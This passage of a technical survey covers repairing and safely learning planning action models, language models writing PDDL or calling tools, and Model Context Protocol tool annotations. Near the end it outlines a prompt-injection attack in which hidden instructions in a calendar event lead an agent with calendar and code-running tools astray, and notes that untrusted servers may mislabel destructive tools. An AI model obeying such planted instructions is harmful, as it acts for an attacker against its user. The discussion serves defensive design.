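A record of a plan that worked is better evidence. In *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*, Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot (2026) look for the smallest set of changes that makes the model accept such a plan. Their method may remove a precondition, or add or remove an effect. Preferring few changes keeps it from deleting every precondition, which would make the model accept almost any plan.

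One repair method encodes the recorded plan as a list of constraints. Each precondition must be supplied by an earlier effect or the initial state, and must stay true until the action uses it. A general constraint solver then finds the smallest correction to the model. The method also works when the user gives only part of the plan, for example that the agent unlocked some door without saying which. On complete plans, it was competitive with the existing program by Lin, Grastien and Bercher. On partly specified plans, it did substantially better than earlier work.

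The smallest repair may still not be the right one. Suppose a record shows that somebody began with the power off, unlocked the door and then printed a badge. The model may wrongly list power as a precondition of printing, or it may omit that unlocking the door switches the power on. Correcting either error would make the model fit the record, so the program can't determine which correction is right.

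Plans that worked also cannot reveal a missing precondition, because adding a precondition never makes a model accept more plans. A program needs a failed plan to detect one. Lin and colleagues included failed plans in 2025, which lets their program add preconditions too. For example, if someone without a badge can't open a door, that suggests the lock requires a badge, which successful visits with a badge could not show.

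Other recent work draws on different evidence. Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues (2025), in *On the Gains from Using Action Observations in Domain Repair*, extend their planning-based method to use partial observations of the actions someone took. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses language models to repair models written in PDDL, the standard language for planning models, favouring repairs that make sense given what the actions and facts mean.

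An agent can also keep several repairs and use later observations to choose between them. In Hwang and Won's simulation, the controller first committed to the single correction a language model had proposed. Dividing the weight equally between that correction and all those that fitted the observations lowered the cost by 2.14%, before the controller bought any tests. The saving was small and came mostly from a few of the devices.

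### Facts for which the model has no words

Like annotations, these repairs can use only facts already in the model, so none of them could discover that printing needs paper. In *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) survey work that modifies planning problems. They find that researchers seldom change the set of facts, with one exception that lets a planner create new objects. They also find no repair method that invents a new action.

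*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HUME, a system that lets a household robot add new facts to its model. HUME starts with a partial model of the home and an instruction such as "serve a heated chicken burger on the coffee table". It compares the goal with the model to find what is missing. A language model then proposes hypotheses to fill the gap, such as that the fridge contains a burger, that the burger is chicken, or that pressing a certain button heats food.

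Each hypothesis has a condition for checking it. To check that a burger is in the fridge, the robot must be at the fridge with the door open. To check what kind of burger it is, the robot may have to pick it up. One hypothesis can also depend on another, as a hypothesis about the burger's filling matters only if the burger exists.

HUME gives the planner an action for checking each hypothesis and plans as if the check will succeed. It also adds a large penalty to actions that rely on an unchecked hypothesis, so the planner tends to check first. During execution, an object detector or a model that answers questions about images checks whether the hypothesis is true. If it is false, the language model generates another and the robot replans.

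In a demonstration with a microwave, the robot had to defrost food for 40 seconds but did not know how much time one press of the increase button would add. It guessed ten seconds, pressed the button and saw that the time had risen by five. It corrected the button's effect in its model and set the timer to 40 seconds.

Xiao and colleagues compared three ways of handling missing knowledge: leaving the model as it was, adding the hypotheses as established facts, and adding them as uncertain claims to check. They tried each with a conventional planner and a language-model planner, GPT-4.1 from April 2025.

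One simulation used machines that heat, wet or clean blocks, with the labels missing from half of them. Another had eight household tasks in five homes. A real robot attempted five tasks, three times each, in a three-room home. Planners without hypotheses consistently failed in the block simulation. Adding hypotheses as facts helped considerably, and checking them led to more successes and shorter routes. When more of the block world was unknown, the treatment of hypotheses mattered more than the choice of planner.

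On the real robot, the experimenters repeated failed movements until they worked and corrected the scene by hand when the robot dropped something. The results therefore show how well HUME plans, but are weaker evidence of how often an unattended robot would complete the task.

HUME gets new vocabulary only from the instruction. The robot can look for a chicken burger because somebody asked for one, but if somebody asks for a badge and the printer is out of paper, the request doesn't mention paper. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest using execution failures as another source of new concepts.

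HUME also proposes only what would help to reach the goal. It might propose that a button turns on the light, but not that unlocking a door cuts the power. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that its optimism may also make the robot too bold when a mistake would have serious consequences. Looking into a fridge is harmless, but pressing an unfamiliar button may not be, and that may be the only way to find out what the button does.

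## Learning action models that permit only what has been shown to work

An agent that can't risk trying an unfamiliar action may still be able to learn from recordings of people who took it. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider an agent that starts with no action descriptions, only recordings of plans that somebody, such as a human operator, carried out successfully. The agent's own plans must not fail. One example is a team of tiny robots that deliver a drug inside a patient's body and probably cannot make a new plan after a failure. Unlike Goalie, such an agent can't learn about actions by trying them, so it builds a model that permits only what the recordings show to work. The methods that grew out of this idea are known as safe action model (SAM) learning.

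### Three recorded uses of a lock

A recording gives the complete state before and after each action. For every action in the recordings, the learner applies two rules:

1. It keeps as a precondition every literal that was true before all recorded uses of the action.
2. It lists as an effect every literal that was false before some recorded use and true after it.

Suppose unlocking the door works without a badge and always cuts the power, but the agent knows neither fact. In all three recorded uses, the power happened to be off already.

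| Use | State before | State after | Preconditions kept so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | badge, power off, locked | badge, power off, unlocked | badge, power off, locked |
| 2 | no badge, power off, locked | no badge, power off, unlocked | power off, locked |
| 3 | no badge, power off, unlocked | no badge, power off, unlocked | power off |

The second use shows that the lock opens without a badge, and the third shows that the action also works on an unlocked door. The learned description therefore has one precondition, that the power is off, and one effect, that the door is unlocked. It differs from the true description in two ways: the real action also works when the power is on, and it cuts the power.

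### Why the missing effect does no harm

The learned description omits that the action cuts the power, the same effect that made the plan to unlock first and then print fail. The omission is harmless here because the planner can use the action only when the power is already off, so cutting it changes nothing.

The same holds for any effect that the recordings don't show. An effect can stay hidden only if its literal was already true before every recorded use, so the first rule keeps that literal as a precondition. The learner drops the precondition only after a recorded use in which the literal was false beforehand, and that use would reveal the effect. If a fourth recording showed somebody unlocking the door with the power on, it would also show the power going off, and the learner would remove the precondition and add the effect at the same time.

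Stern and Juba call a learned model safe if it satisfies the following condition for every state $s$ and action $a$, where primes mark the learned model:

$$Pre'(a)\subseteq s\;\rightarrow\;\big(Pre(a)\subseteq s\;\wedge\;next'(s,a)=next(s,a)\big)$$

Whenever the learned model permits an action, the action works and leads to the predicted state. It works because the first rule keeps every real precondition, since each one was true before every successful use. The same guarantee applies to each step of a plan in turn, so the whole plan works as predicted. An ordinary planner can therefore use the learned model without any special handling of incompleteness.

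### What the guarantee assumes

The recordings must be correct and show the whole state. If a faulty sensor reports that the power was on both before and after one use of the lock, the learner drops the precondition without finding the effect, and the model is no longer safe. The actions must also be deterministic, and in the original method an action's effects cannot depend on the state in which it is taken.

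As with annotations, the learner can be cautious only about facts already in the model, so it may still permit printing without paper.

Within these limits, the guarantee holds for any problem the agent faces, unlike a frame axiom that is only usually true. A safe model makes no prediction about an action in states where it might behave differently.

### Solvable problems without a plan

Suppose the agent starts with the power on, no badge and a locked door, and has learned everything about printing from the recordings. Printing first and then unlocking would work. But in the learned model, unlocking requires the power to be off and no action switches it off, so the planner finds no plan. An action that never occurs in the recordings is missing from the model.

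Juba, Le and Stern (2021) prove in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* that no other safe model that fits the same recordings permits more plans than the learned one. If a literal was true before every recorded use of an action, the action may really need that literal, since a model with that precondition fits the recordings. Any learner that offers the same guarantee must therefore keep the precondition, even if the action does not need it, unless the learner has information from another source.

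The building manager could supply completeness statements, but one may not be enough. If she writes $DoesNotRelyOn(unlock,power)$, the agent knows that the lock works with the power on, but it still can't predict whether unlocking will leave the power on. The learner can drop the precondition only after she also states how unlocking affects the power.

### How many recordings are enough

More recordings remove unnecessary preconditions, so the agent can solve more problems. Let $|A|$ be the number of actions and $|X|$ the number of state variables, each with at most $d$ possible values. Stern and Juba show that it is enough to have

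$$m\geq\frac{2|A|\ln d}{\epsilon}\left(|X|+\log_2\frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

recordings. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent then finds a plan for all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the solvable problems, provided that it meets the same mix of problems as the people in the recordings did. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the badge example, which has two actions and three facts, needs 517 recordings. The building with 50 actions and 200 facts needs about 292,000.

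The second figure is probably too low, because the proof counts the values a precondition can require of each variable but seems to omit the case where it requires none. Including that case, as Juba and colleagues did in 2021, raises the figure to about 440,000. Both figures are worst cases, and far fewer recordings are often enough.

The bound concerns only how many plans the agent misses. The agent's plans are safe whether it has learned from one recording or 292,000. Halving $\epsilon$ doubles the number of recordings needed, while reducing $\delta$ adds few.

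A small $\epsilon$ doesn't make "no plan found" a reliable answer. If a fraction $\mu$ of all problems is solvable, the share of these answers that are wrong can be as high as

$$\frac{\epsilon\mu}{1-(1-\epsilon)\mu}$$

If $\epsilon$ is 5% and 90% of problems are solvable, up to 31% of the problems the agent gives up on have a solution. If half are solvable, that share is below 5%.

### Between the most cautious and the most permissive model

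Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, add a model that may permit too much rather than too little. They compare models by their transitions, each consisting of a state, an action the model permits there, and the state that follows. A learned model is sound, or safe, if all its transitions are also transitions of the true model. It is complete if it contains every transition of the true model.

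A plan from a sound model is certain to work. A complete model may yield plans that fail, but if it yields none, no plan exists. An agent with both models can therefore distinguish an unsolvable problem from one it doesn't know how to solve safely.

Both models come from limits that the recordings place on an action. If $s$ and $s'$ are the complete sets of literals true before and after a recorded use, then

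$$\emptyset\subseteq Pre(a)\subseteq\bigcap s\qquad\qquad\bigcup(s'\setminus s)\subseteq Eff(a)\subseteq\bigcap s'$$

where the unions and intersections run over all recorded uses of $a$. A literal can be a precondition only if it was true before every use, and an effect only if it was true after every use. The sound model takes the largest set of preconditions and the smallest set of effects. For the three recorded uses of the lock, the limits give this table:

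| | Certain | Possible | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | none | power off | power on, badge, no badge, locked, unlocked |
| Effects | unlocked | power off | power on, badge, no badge, locked |

A modeller would otherwise fill in these columns by hand. The possible entries serve as incompleteness annotations, and the ruled-out entries serve as completeness statements, which Garland and Lesh had hoped a program might learn. Everything still unspecified about the lock concerns the power.

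A planner such as DeFault could continue from here by considering the four completions that the two possible entries give. If the power is on at the start, printing first succeeds in two of the completions, and unlocking first succeeds in one. The sound model yields no plan, but the difference between the models gives the agent a reason to prefer printing first if it has to act.

Successful uses can rule out a precondition but never confirm one, so Aineto and Scala also let their program, VSLAM, learn from failures. If somebody tried the lock with the power on and it failed, the agent would know that the lock needs the power off, because no other possible precondition remains. After only the first recorded use, a failure without a badge and with the power on would show only that the lock needs a badge, or the power off, or both. A list of independent annotations cannot express this, so the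 complete model stores the alternatives. It also allows an action to have several outcomes, such as the power going off or staying on.

If the two limits meet, the agent knows that it has found the true description. Sometimes they never meet. For example, printing runs only with the power on, so no recording can show whether printing would itself switch the power on, but this doesn't affect any plan. If no model fits all the recordings, either a recording is wrong or the action is one that the models cannot describe. A lock that cuts the power only while the alarm is armed would cause this conflict once the recordings showed both outcomes.

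In tests on four standard planning domains, Aineto and Scala measured how well each model distinguished real transitions from failed attempts. The complete model generally did better after few records and the sound model after many, though the result depended on the domain and the number of failures in the records. They suggest, without testing it, that an agent could learn faster by seeking out cases where the two models disagree.

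### One description for many objects

The 2017 method learns about each combination of action and objects separately. Recording a truck's move from A to B doesn't help it learn about moving the truck from B to C, and a model learned with eight blocks can't be used with nine. Juba and colleagues apply the same rules to schemas, so each recorded move is evidence about all moves. In their example with a truck, a package and three locations, three recordings with eight actions in total are enough to learn the true model. The earlier method would need at least ten recorded actions to cover each combination once.

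The bound changes accordingly. Let $N$ be the number of ways to fill the slots of a fact with the objects that an action names, added up over all facts and actions. It is enough to have

$$m\geq\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(2N\ln 3+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

recordings, however many objects there are. In the truck example, $N$ is 6, so 324 recordings suffice for 5% and 5%, about a hundred times as many as the example actually used.

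The program found the true model after one recording in eleven of twelve domains from planning competitions, and after two in the other, Parking. It never needed more recorded actions than FAMA, an earlier learner that can work from partial recordings but doesn't guarantee safe plans. For the largest Floortile problem, it needed 16 recorded actions, compared with 52 for FAMA.

These numbers are so low partly because the learner considers only facts about the objects that an action names. If "power" is a fact about the printer, the learner never checks whether "unlock door $d$" affects it, because that action doesn't name the printer. The guarantee assumes that actions have no such effects, so it excludes the wiring fault that makes the badge example difficult. A modeller could add the printer to the schema, but she would have to suspect a connection first. Aineto and Scala enlarged schemas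 in this way to make their tests harder, and the number of distinct recorded actions grew by a factor of 10 to 30.

A recording can also be ambiguous when one object fills two slots. Suppose somebody connects a printer to itself and the printer goes online. The recording doesn't show whether the action brings online the printer in the first slot, the second or both. An extended version of the algorithm permits connecting two different printers only if both are already online, until another recording settles the question.

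### Effects that depend on circumstances

*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) deals with effects that occur only under some condition. Its example is a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. For each possible effect, the paper's program, Conditional-SAM, lists all the conditions that could trigger it and crosses out those that a recording contradicts.

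Suppose the recordings show that unlocking sometimes cuts the power, and that the trigger is either an armed alarm or night mode, but not which. The learned model then permits unlocking with the power on in two cases. If the alarm is off and the building is in day mode, the power will stay on. If the alarm is armed and the building is in night mode, the power will go off. If only one of the two possible triggers is present, the agent can't predict the result, so it may unlock the door only if the power is already off.

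The modeller must set the maximum number of literals in a condition in advance. With 200 facts, there are 400 possible conditions of one literal, about 80,000 of two and more than ten million of three. The number of recordings needed grows exponentially with this maximum, and Mordoch and colleagues prove that exponential growth is unavoidable for any learner with the safety guarantee.

They tested the program on six domains, training it on some solved problems and giving the planner 60 seconds for each new one.

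| Domain | New problems solved | Why others went unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite, Maintenance, Miconic | 100% | |
| Citycar | 25% | time ran out |
| Briefcase | 16% | the planner used too much memory or other resources, or time ran out |
| Nurikabe | none | |

The paper's text gives 19% for Briefcase. The failures in Citycar and Briefcase are more likely due to long, complicated learned preconditions, which slowed the planner down, than to excessive caution, since the learned models permitted at least 99% of the recorded uses that the true models permit. In Citycar, more recordings reduced the number of problems solved. A single recording did not include the action of destroying a road, and once the program had learned that action, the planner ran out of time more often.

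### Quantities

Facts such as "the battery holds 40% of its charge" need another rule, because a robot may never be in exactly the same numerical state twice. Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, assume that numerical preconditions are linear inequalities, so an action that works at two points also works everywhere on the line between them. Their program, N-SAM, permits an action inside the smallest convex region containing all the recorded successes and fits the effects by linear regression.

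A robot that has driven with its battery at 40% and at 90% may therefore drive at 60%, but not at 30% or at 95%. A person would find it absurd to forbid driving at 95% because she knows that extra charge does no harm, but the recordings don't contain that knowledge.

For an action involving $n$ quantities, N-SAM needs at least $n+1$ sufficiently different recorded states before it permits the action. In one example, the recordings show workers moving between farms three times, but the action involves three quantities and so requires four states. N-SAM therefore rejects it even in the three states where it worked. An improved version, N-SAM\*, permits the action in those states and the ones between them, and includes every action that occurs at least once. Mordoch and colleagues report that N-SAM\* learned models at least as good as N-SAM's in their test domains, and significantly better in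 two.

If an action may require one quantity to be at most as large as another, no fixed number of recordings can guarantee that an agent using a safely learned model will solve most problems. The guarantee is possible when each quantity is limited separately.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Researchers have begun to weaken the other premises. Mordoch and colleagues list versions of SAM for random effects and for partly observed states, and *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (2026) concerns recordings that contain little information about either the actions or the states. Juba and colleagues expect their method could handle random sensor errors if the error rates are known, but the model would then be safe only with high probability. If the actions are also random and each fact has its own unknown error rate, they think learning a safe model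 is impossible, because a real precondition that is sometimes misread looks the same as a fact that merely tends to accompany success.

A robot that reads the state from camera images faces this uncertainty whenever it plans. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) proposes a weaker standard of safety. The planner collects possible states until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and counts an action as safe if its preconditions hold in all of them. Suppose the most likely state has a probability of 60% and the threshold is 95%. The chance of an unsafe action is then at most 5%, compared with up to 40% for a robot that plans only for the most likely state. The chance reaches 40% only if that robot's action is unsafe in every other state, so the real difference may be smaller.

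This standard covers uncertainty about the state but takes the preconditions as given. A robot that also had to learn them from camera images would be unsure which recordings to trust. If it is only 95% sure that the power was on when somebody unlocked the door, it cannot remove the precondition "power off" without losing the original guarantee.

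## Language models that write action models or call tools

Unlike a safe learner, which can permit an action only after somebody has recorded it, a language model can write an action model without any recordings, because its training data include descriptions of how printers and locks usually work. From the sentence "this action prints a visitor's badge", it may infer that the printer needs power, and even that it needs paper, which the badge example's model omits, but such inferences are not guaranteed to be right.

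Language models also act without a planner, by calling tools. A tool is a function that a program provides to the model, such as searching a mailbox or deleting a file, with a short description of what it does. That description is the agent's action model for the tool, and it can leave out the same things as the building manager's.

### Gaps filled without a mark

*SPAR* (2025) defines a task in which a language model writes action models for flying robots. The language model receives prose descriptions of the domain and of each action, some of which may be incomplete. It has to write the preconditions and effects in PDDL without seeing the correct version, and a classical planner then plans with the result.

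Ordinary PDDL either lists a precondition or omits it, so once the language model has added "power" to printing, nothing in the PDDL shows that the manager never mentioned it. That guess is probably right, but a wrong one can do harm that the methods for incomplete models would not detect. Garland and Lesh's theorems and DeFault's formulas both assume that every listed entry is correct, so both would treat an invented effect as real.

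A planner's failure to find a plan is the easiest sign that something is missing. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a group of specialised language-model agents that write and revise PDDL, one of which handles missing facts in the initial state. It traces each action's requirements back to the facts that must be true at the start and adds any that are absent. Its instructions allow it to add only facts that must be true according to the specification. This limit is hard to apply when the specification doesn't cover a fact. If the manager never said whether the power is on, adding "power is on" makes the badge problem solvable, whether or not the power is on in the actual building.

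Names provide another kind of evidence, available before anyone runs a plan. In one of its two set-ups, *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* gives the language model only the flawed domain. The model infers what each action is meant to do from the names of the actions and facts. It then proposes and justifies changes, each adding or removing one precondition or effect. This should work well for the robot barman whose "clean glass" action doesn't make the glass clean. It is unlikely to reveal that unlocking a door cuts the power, because that depends on the wiring of one building. The prompt also forbids new facts, so the language model cannot add one about paper.

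The other set-up adds recorded plans that worked or failed. For a failed plan, the repaired model must allow every action before the failure and forbid the one that failed. As with other repair methods, several repairs may fit the same record, and names don't always help to choose between them. Suppose printing fails after somebody unlocks the door. One repair could say that unlocking the door cuts the printer's power, and another that printing requires the door to be locked. Both sound equally odd to someone who doesn't know that the lock and the printer share a circuit.

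*PSALM-V* (2025) prompts a language model with the current guess about an action's preconditions and effects, an image of the problem and a plan that has run in the environment. The prompt instructs the model to supply missing entries, correct wrong ones and ignore failures caused by the robot's instability. The model can misjudge which failures to ignore. For example, if a faulty gripper drops a heavy ball and the model attributes the drop to an unsteady arm, it will not add the missing precondition.

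### One guess or several

With these prompts, the language model produces a single corrected action model or a list of recommended changes. The repair prompt comes closest to marking doubt, because the language model's suggestions are returned separately, each with a reason. A modeller could enter them as possible preconditions and effects instead of applying them, and a planner such as DeFault could then look for a plan that works whether or not they are right. To weight the suggestions, the modeller would first need to know how often the language model's suggestions are correct. Hwang and Won's controller already does something similar on a small scale, by dividing its weight between a language model's correction and other corrections that fit the observations.

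Other systems keep several guesses about the state. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. LLM-DP maintains a distribution over sampled worlds, and Tru-POMDP generates hypotheses about unseen objects and the goal before it searches for a plan. The paper adds that few systems combine planning under uncertainty with models written by a language model.

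An experiment with the Coin Collector game shows what can happen when a language model has to write down a guess in a format that can't mark it as uncertain. The agent knows which of nine rooms contains a coin but not how the rooms connect. An "aggressive" agent guesses the missing connections and plans the whole route. A "conservative" agent plans only with what it has observed, usually as far as the next unexplored room. Some aggressive agents also received statistics, for example that one room lies directly east of another 86% of the time.

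Huang and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, both as planners and as writers of PDDL, and found that the models treated the statistics nearly as facts. In PDDL, a connection with an 86% chance of existing becomes an ordinary connection. The planner therefore treats a route that relies on three such connections as certain, although all three exist only about 64% of the time if their chances are independent.

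Aggressive and conservative agents solved similar shares of the problems. With the statistics, the aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model. Without the statistics, they needed about as many calls as the conservative agents and made far more failed attempts. In a second environment, with household tasks that required common sense, the aggressive PDDL writer failed less often than the conservative one, so guessing is not always riskier.

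Guessing did little harm in the experiment because the statistics were always accurate for the set of problems and a wrong guess led only to a rejected move. The agents also knew what each action does and lacked only facts about the state. An agent discovers a wrong guess about a connection when it tries to go through it, but a wrong guess about a side effect can stay hidden until a later step needs a fact that the action made false.

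### Tracking what an action changes

An agent that plans in its head, so to speak, must also apply the action model correctly. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, built a system in which a language model simulates actions one at a time:

1. One call extracts the initial state, the sequence of actions and the question from a problem in ordinary English.
2. For each action, the system calls the language model again with the current state and a handwritten description of the domain. The model checks whether the action's preconditions hold and returns the new state of every object.
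3. A last call answers the question from the final state.

ProRAC applies the next-state rule with a language model in place of the set operations. Wu and Liu tested it on 14 domains from three benchmarks, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about effects in four domains of ActionReasoningBench, whose problems contain up to 19 actions. In each cell, the first figure is for the language model with a plain prompt and the second is for ProRAC.

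| Domain | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 79.1 → 90.7 | 58.1 → 44.2 | 81.4 → 86.1 |
| Mystery | 45.5 → 91.3 | 52.2 → 65.2 | 52.2 → 100 |
| Grippers | 90.4 → 97.7 | 84.6 → 59.6 | 90.4 → 100 |
| Satellite | 79.1 → 100 | 62.5 → 83.3 | 70.8 → 100 |

Simulating one action at a time helped the two larger models in all four domains but made GPT-4o-mini considerably worse in two of them. GPT-4o-mini likely did worse because each step builds on the state from the previous one, so one error can make all later states wrong. The larger models' gain may come partly from the examples in ProRAC's prompts, since DeepSeek-V3 reached 91.3% in Mystery with two worked examples and no separate calls. The benchmark contained wrong labels, and Wu and Liu corrected those they found but could not check every question.

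They sorted the remaining errors into types, without counting them, and related three types to the classical problems of reasoning about action:

- **Frame problem:** The language model changed objects that the action doesn't affect, or left unchanged some that it does.
- **Ramification problem:** After moving a block from the top of another to the table, the model recorded that the moved block was clear but forgot that the block underneath was now clear too.
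- **Qualification problem:** The model failed to see that an action's preconditions were met, or added preconditions of its own. GPT-4o-mini was especially prone to adding them.

The parallel is loose. The classical problems concern what a modeller has to write down, but here the modeller had already written down the preconditions and effects, and the language model misapplied them. The blocks example also need not involve an indirect effect, since standard blocks-world descriptions list the lower block becoming clear as a direct effect of picking up the upper one.

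Adding preconditions counts as an error only because the benchmarks treat their descriptions as complete. A language model that refuses to print because nobody has mentioned paper gives the wrong answer in a benchmark, but in an office the description may really be missing a precondition. The model has no way to report that the action might also need paper, so it must either ignore the possibility or treat it as settled.

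GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. There is some evidence that newer models still fail to keep track of a state. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the conservative PDDL writer lost accuracy even when the whole map was visible, because it failed to update the agent's location in its PDDL. This resembles the first type of error, in which a model leaves a fact unchanged after an action that changes it. However, the language model was maintaining a file for an external planner, so the result doesn't show that it would get the location wrong if asked directly. The error also involves a direct effect, so it doesn't show whether newer models still overlook indirect effects or invent preconditions.

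### Agents that act without checking the state

Even a complete set of tool descriptions helps only if the agent uses it. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable, in prose that described each action's requirements and effects. They checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. Offline, the language model had to return a whole plan. Online, it acted through tools that either changed the state or only reported it, and a single action with a false precondition ended the attempt. They chose this strict rule for failed actions because such an action could be unsafe in a real system.

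The best offline configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks, but no configuration solved more than 40% online. The online task was no harder, because an agent could fetch the description, work out a full plan as it would offline, and then carry it out. The tool-call budget also allowed an agent to check the state before every action of a shortest plan. Most agents did not do this, and they changed the state far more often than they inspected it. Most failed attempts on solvable tasks ended with an action whose precondition was false. Agents recognised that a task was impossible in under 10% of the attempts at unsolvable tasks.

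Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran 1,800 attempts with four models and found that success varied more between models than between prompting methods. One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was already old by 2026, so the percentages don't measure what the strongest models can do. Still, the comparison shows that agents can fail for reasons other than gaps in their action model.

An explicit record of the state may reduce such failures. *RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents based on GPT-4 on 100 changes that each affected several files, and found that the agents often lost track of their own earlier edits. An agent given a representation of the current state solved 43.9% more tasks. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may need the record less.

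### What silence means for a tool

Tool descriptions in practice are rarely as complete as those in a benchmark. Many agents get tool descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other programs. A server provides the tools, and a client, the application that runs the language model, controls when to call them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits.

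Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained them in a post in March of the following year:

| Annotation | Question | If the server declares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | If it changes something, can the change destroy as well as add? | Yes |
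| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside entities, such as websites? | Yes |

The project has since published a revision of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) describes a plan for two releases a year, so such details may change quickly.

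The post doesn't mention planning research, but its defaults follow the same convention as Garland and Lesh's statements. An unmarked tool might do anything, so the server's author has to rule out dangers. STRIPS and the annotations in DeFault use the opposite convention, in which an unlisted effect counts as impossible.

In the notation of action models, declaring a tool read-only means that $next(s,a)=s$ in every state $s$, which is a completeness statement about all facts at once. Declaring that a tool is not destructive roughly means $DoesNotMakeFalse(a,x)$ for every fact $x$. The statement about repetition is

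$$next(next(s,a),a)=next(s,a)$$

A plain STRIPS action always satisfies this equation under the lenient rule, because adding and deleting the same facts a second time changes nothing. The annotation therefore covers behavior that STRIPS cannot express, such as a payment tool charging the customer again with every call.

In other respects, MCP's annotations express much less than Garland and Lesh's statements. A manager who has traced the cables and offers "unlock door" as a tool cannot use the annotations to declare only that unlocking leaves the power on. She could declare that unlocking is not destructive, but that would also cover the visitor's badge and everything else in the building. None of the four annotations concerns preconditions, so if a program applied FindRisks to a series of tool calls, every call would keep its open precondition, however the server's author had filled in the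 annotations.

A single annotation also has to cover every use of a tool. A tool that runs database commands can run a query that only reads data or a command that deletes a whole table. The tool's author has to declare it destructive, so a client that follows the annotation will ask for confirmation even before harmless queries. The same problem arises with the 30 electric locks that share one schema. According to the March post, a group working on the annotations planned to discuss whether the client should evaluate some of them at runtime, which might allow their values to differ between calls.

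Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol let a server keep a session, so the result of a call could depend on state that the call didn't show. The July revision removes these sessions (*Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary argument. The need for an earlier call is thus visible in the later one, although the handle doesn't show what else the later call requires.

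### Declarations by a stranger

Garland and Lesh assume that the modeller's statements are true, but an MCP client often has no reason to trust a server's statements about its tools, because the server may belong to a stranger. A server can declare a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. The specification therefore calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to distrust it unless they trust the server. The documentation of one development kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is worded more strictly and says clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

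A client that ignores an untrusted server's hints and uses the cautious defaults loses no safety. Each default assumes the more dangerous of the two answers, so departing from a default can only make a tool look safer. The client does lose some convenience, because it may ask for confirmation before a harmless call.

The defaults hide whether an author declared a value or left it out. A tool whose author wrote `destructiveHint: true`, presumably knowing that it can destroy something, ends up with the same value as a tool whose author wrote nothing and may never have considered the question. A client could preserve the difference by recording whether the value was declared. It could then, for instance, tell the user "this tool deletes files" in the first case and "nobody has said what this tool changes" in the second.

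Even a trusted annotation does not restrict what a tool can do. The Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach) wherever an agent needs a guarantee.

### Missing annotations in practice

Cautious defaults protect an agent only if clients apply them. The March post reports that many servers have no annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they follow the defaults. It gives no overall figures, but in the project's own example server, only one of 18 tools had annotations until May, when the project accepted a change that olaservo (2026) had proposed in January in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*. A client that followed the defaults would have treated the other 17 tools as potentially destructive.

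Asking for confirmation before every such call is tedious. According to the post, developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, while companies want more annotations than exist. A client that stops asking about unmarked tools has in effect returned to the STRIPS convention. The same pressure leads a modeller tired of warnings to declare every action complete, but a client can stop asking without anyone making a false statement.

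Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' environment could directly measure how much missing annotations harm an agent, which counting annotations doesn't show. An experimenter could delete a requirement or an effect from the prose description but keep it in the hidden model, as Garland and Lesh did with Fast Forward, and compare the agent's failures before and after. The test could also include false entries, which Garland and Lesh's experiments left out.

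### Tools that are dangerous only together

A tool's annotations describe that tool alone, but danger can come from combining tools. The March post cites what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", an agent that can read private data, encounters text from strangers and can send messages out. Language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions an attacker has hidden in such text. Researchers demonstrated the attack with a calendar event whose description contained hidden instructions, a tool that reads the calendar and another that runs code. Reading a calendar is harmless alone, just as the possible deletion of $q$ in DeFault's three-action plan does no harm until a later action needs $q$.

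An MCP client would need information on which tools read private data, which bring in text from strangers and which can send information out to find such combinations, as DeFault does within a plan. The existing `openWorldHint` provides this only in part, since a search engine and an e-mail program both deal with the outside world. In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one by GitHub and OpenAI to cover trust and sensitive data. With this information about each tool, a client could let the agent read a stranger's calendar event and from then on require approval for any tool that can send data out.
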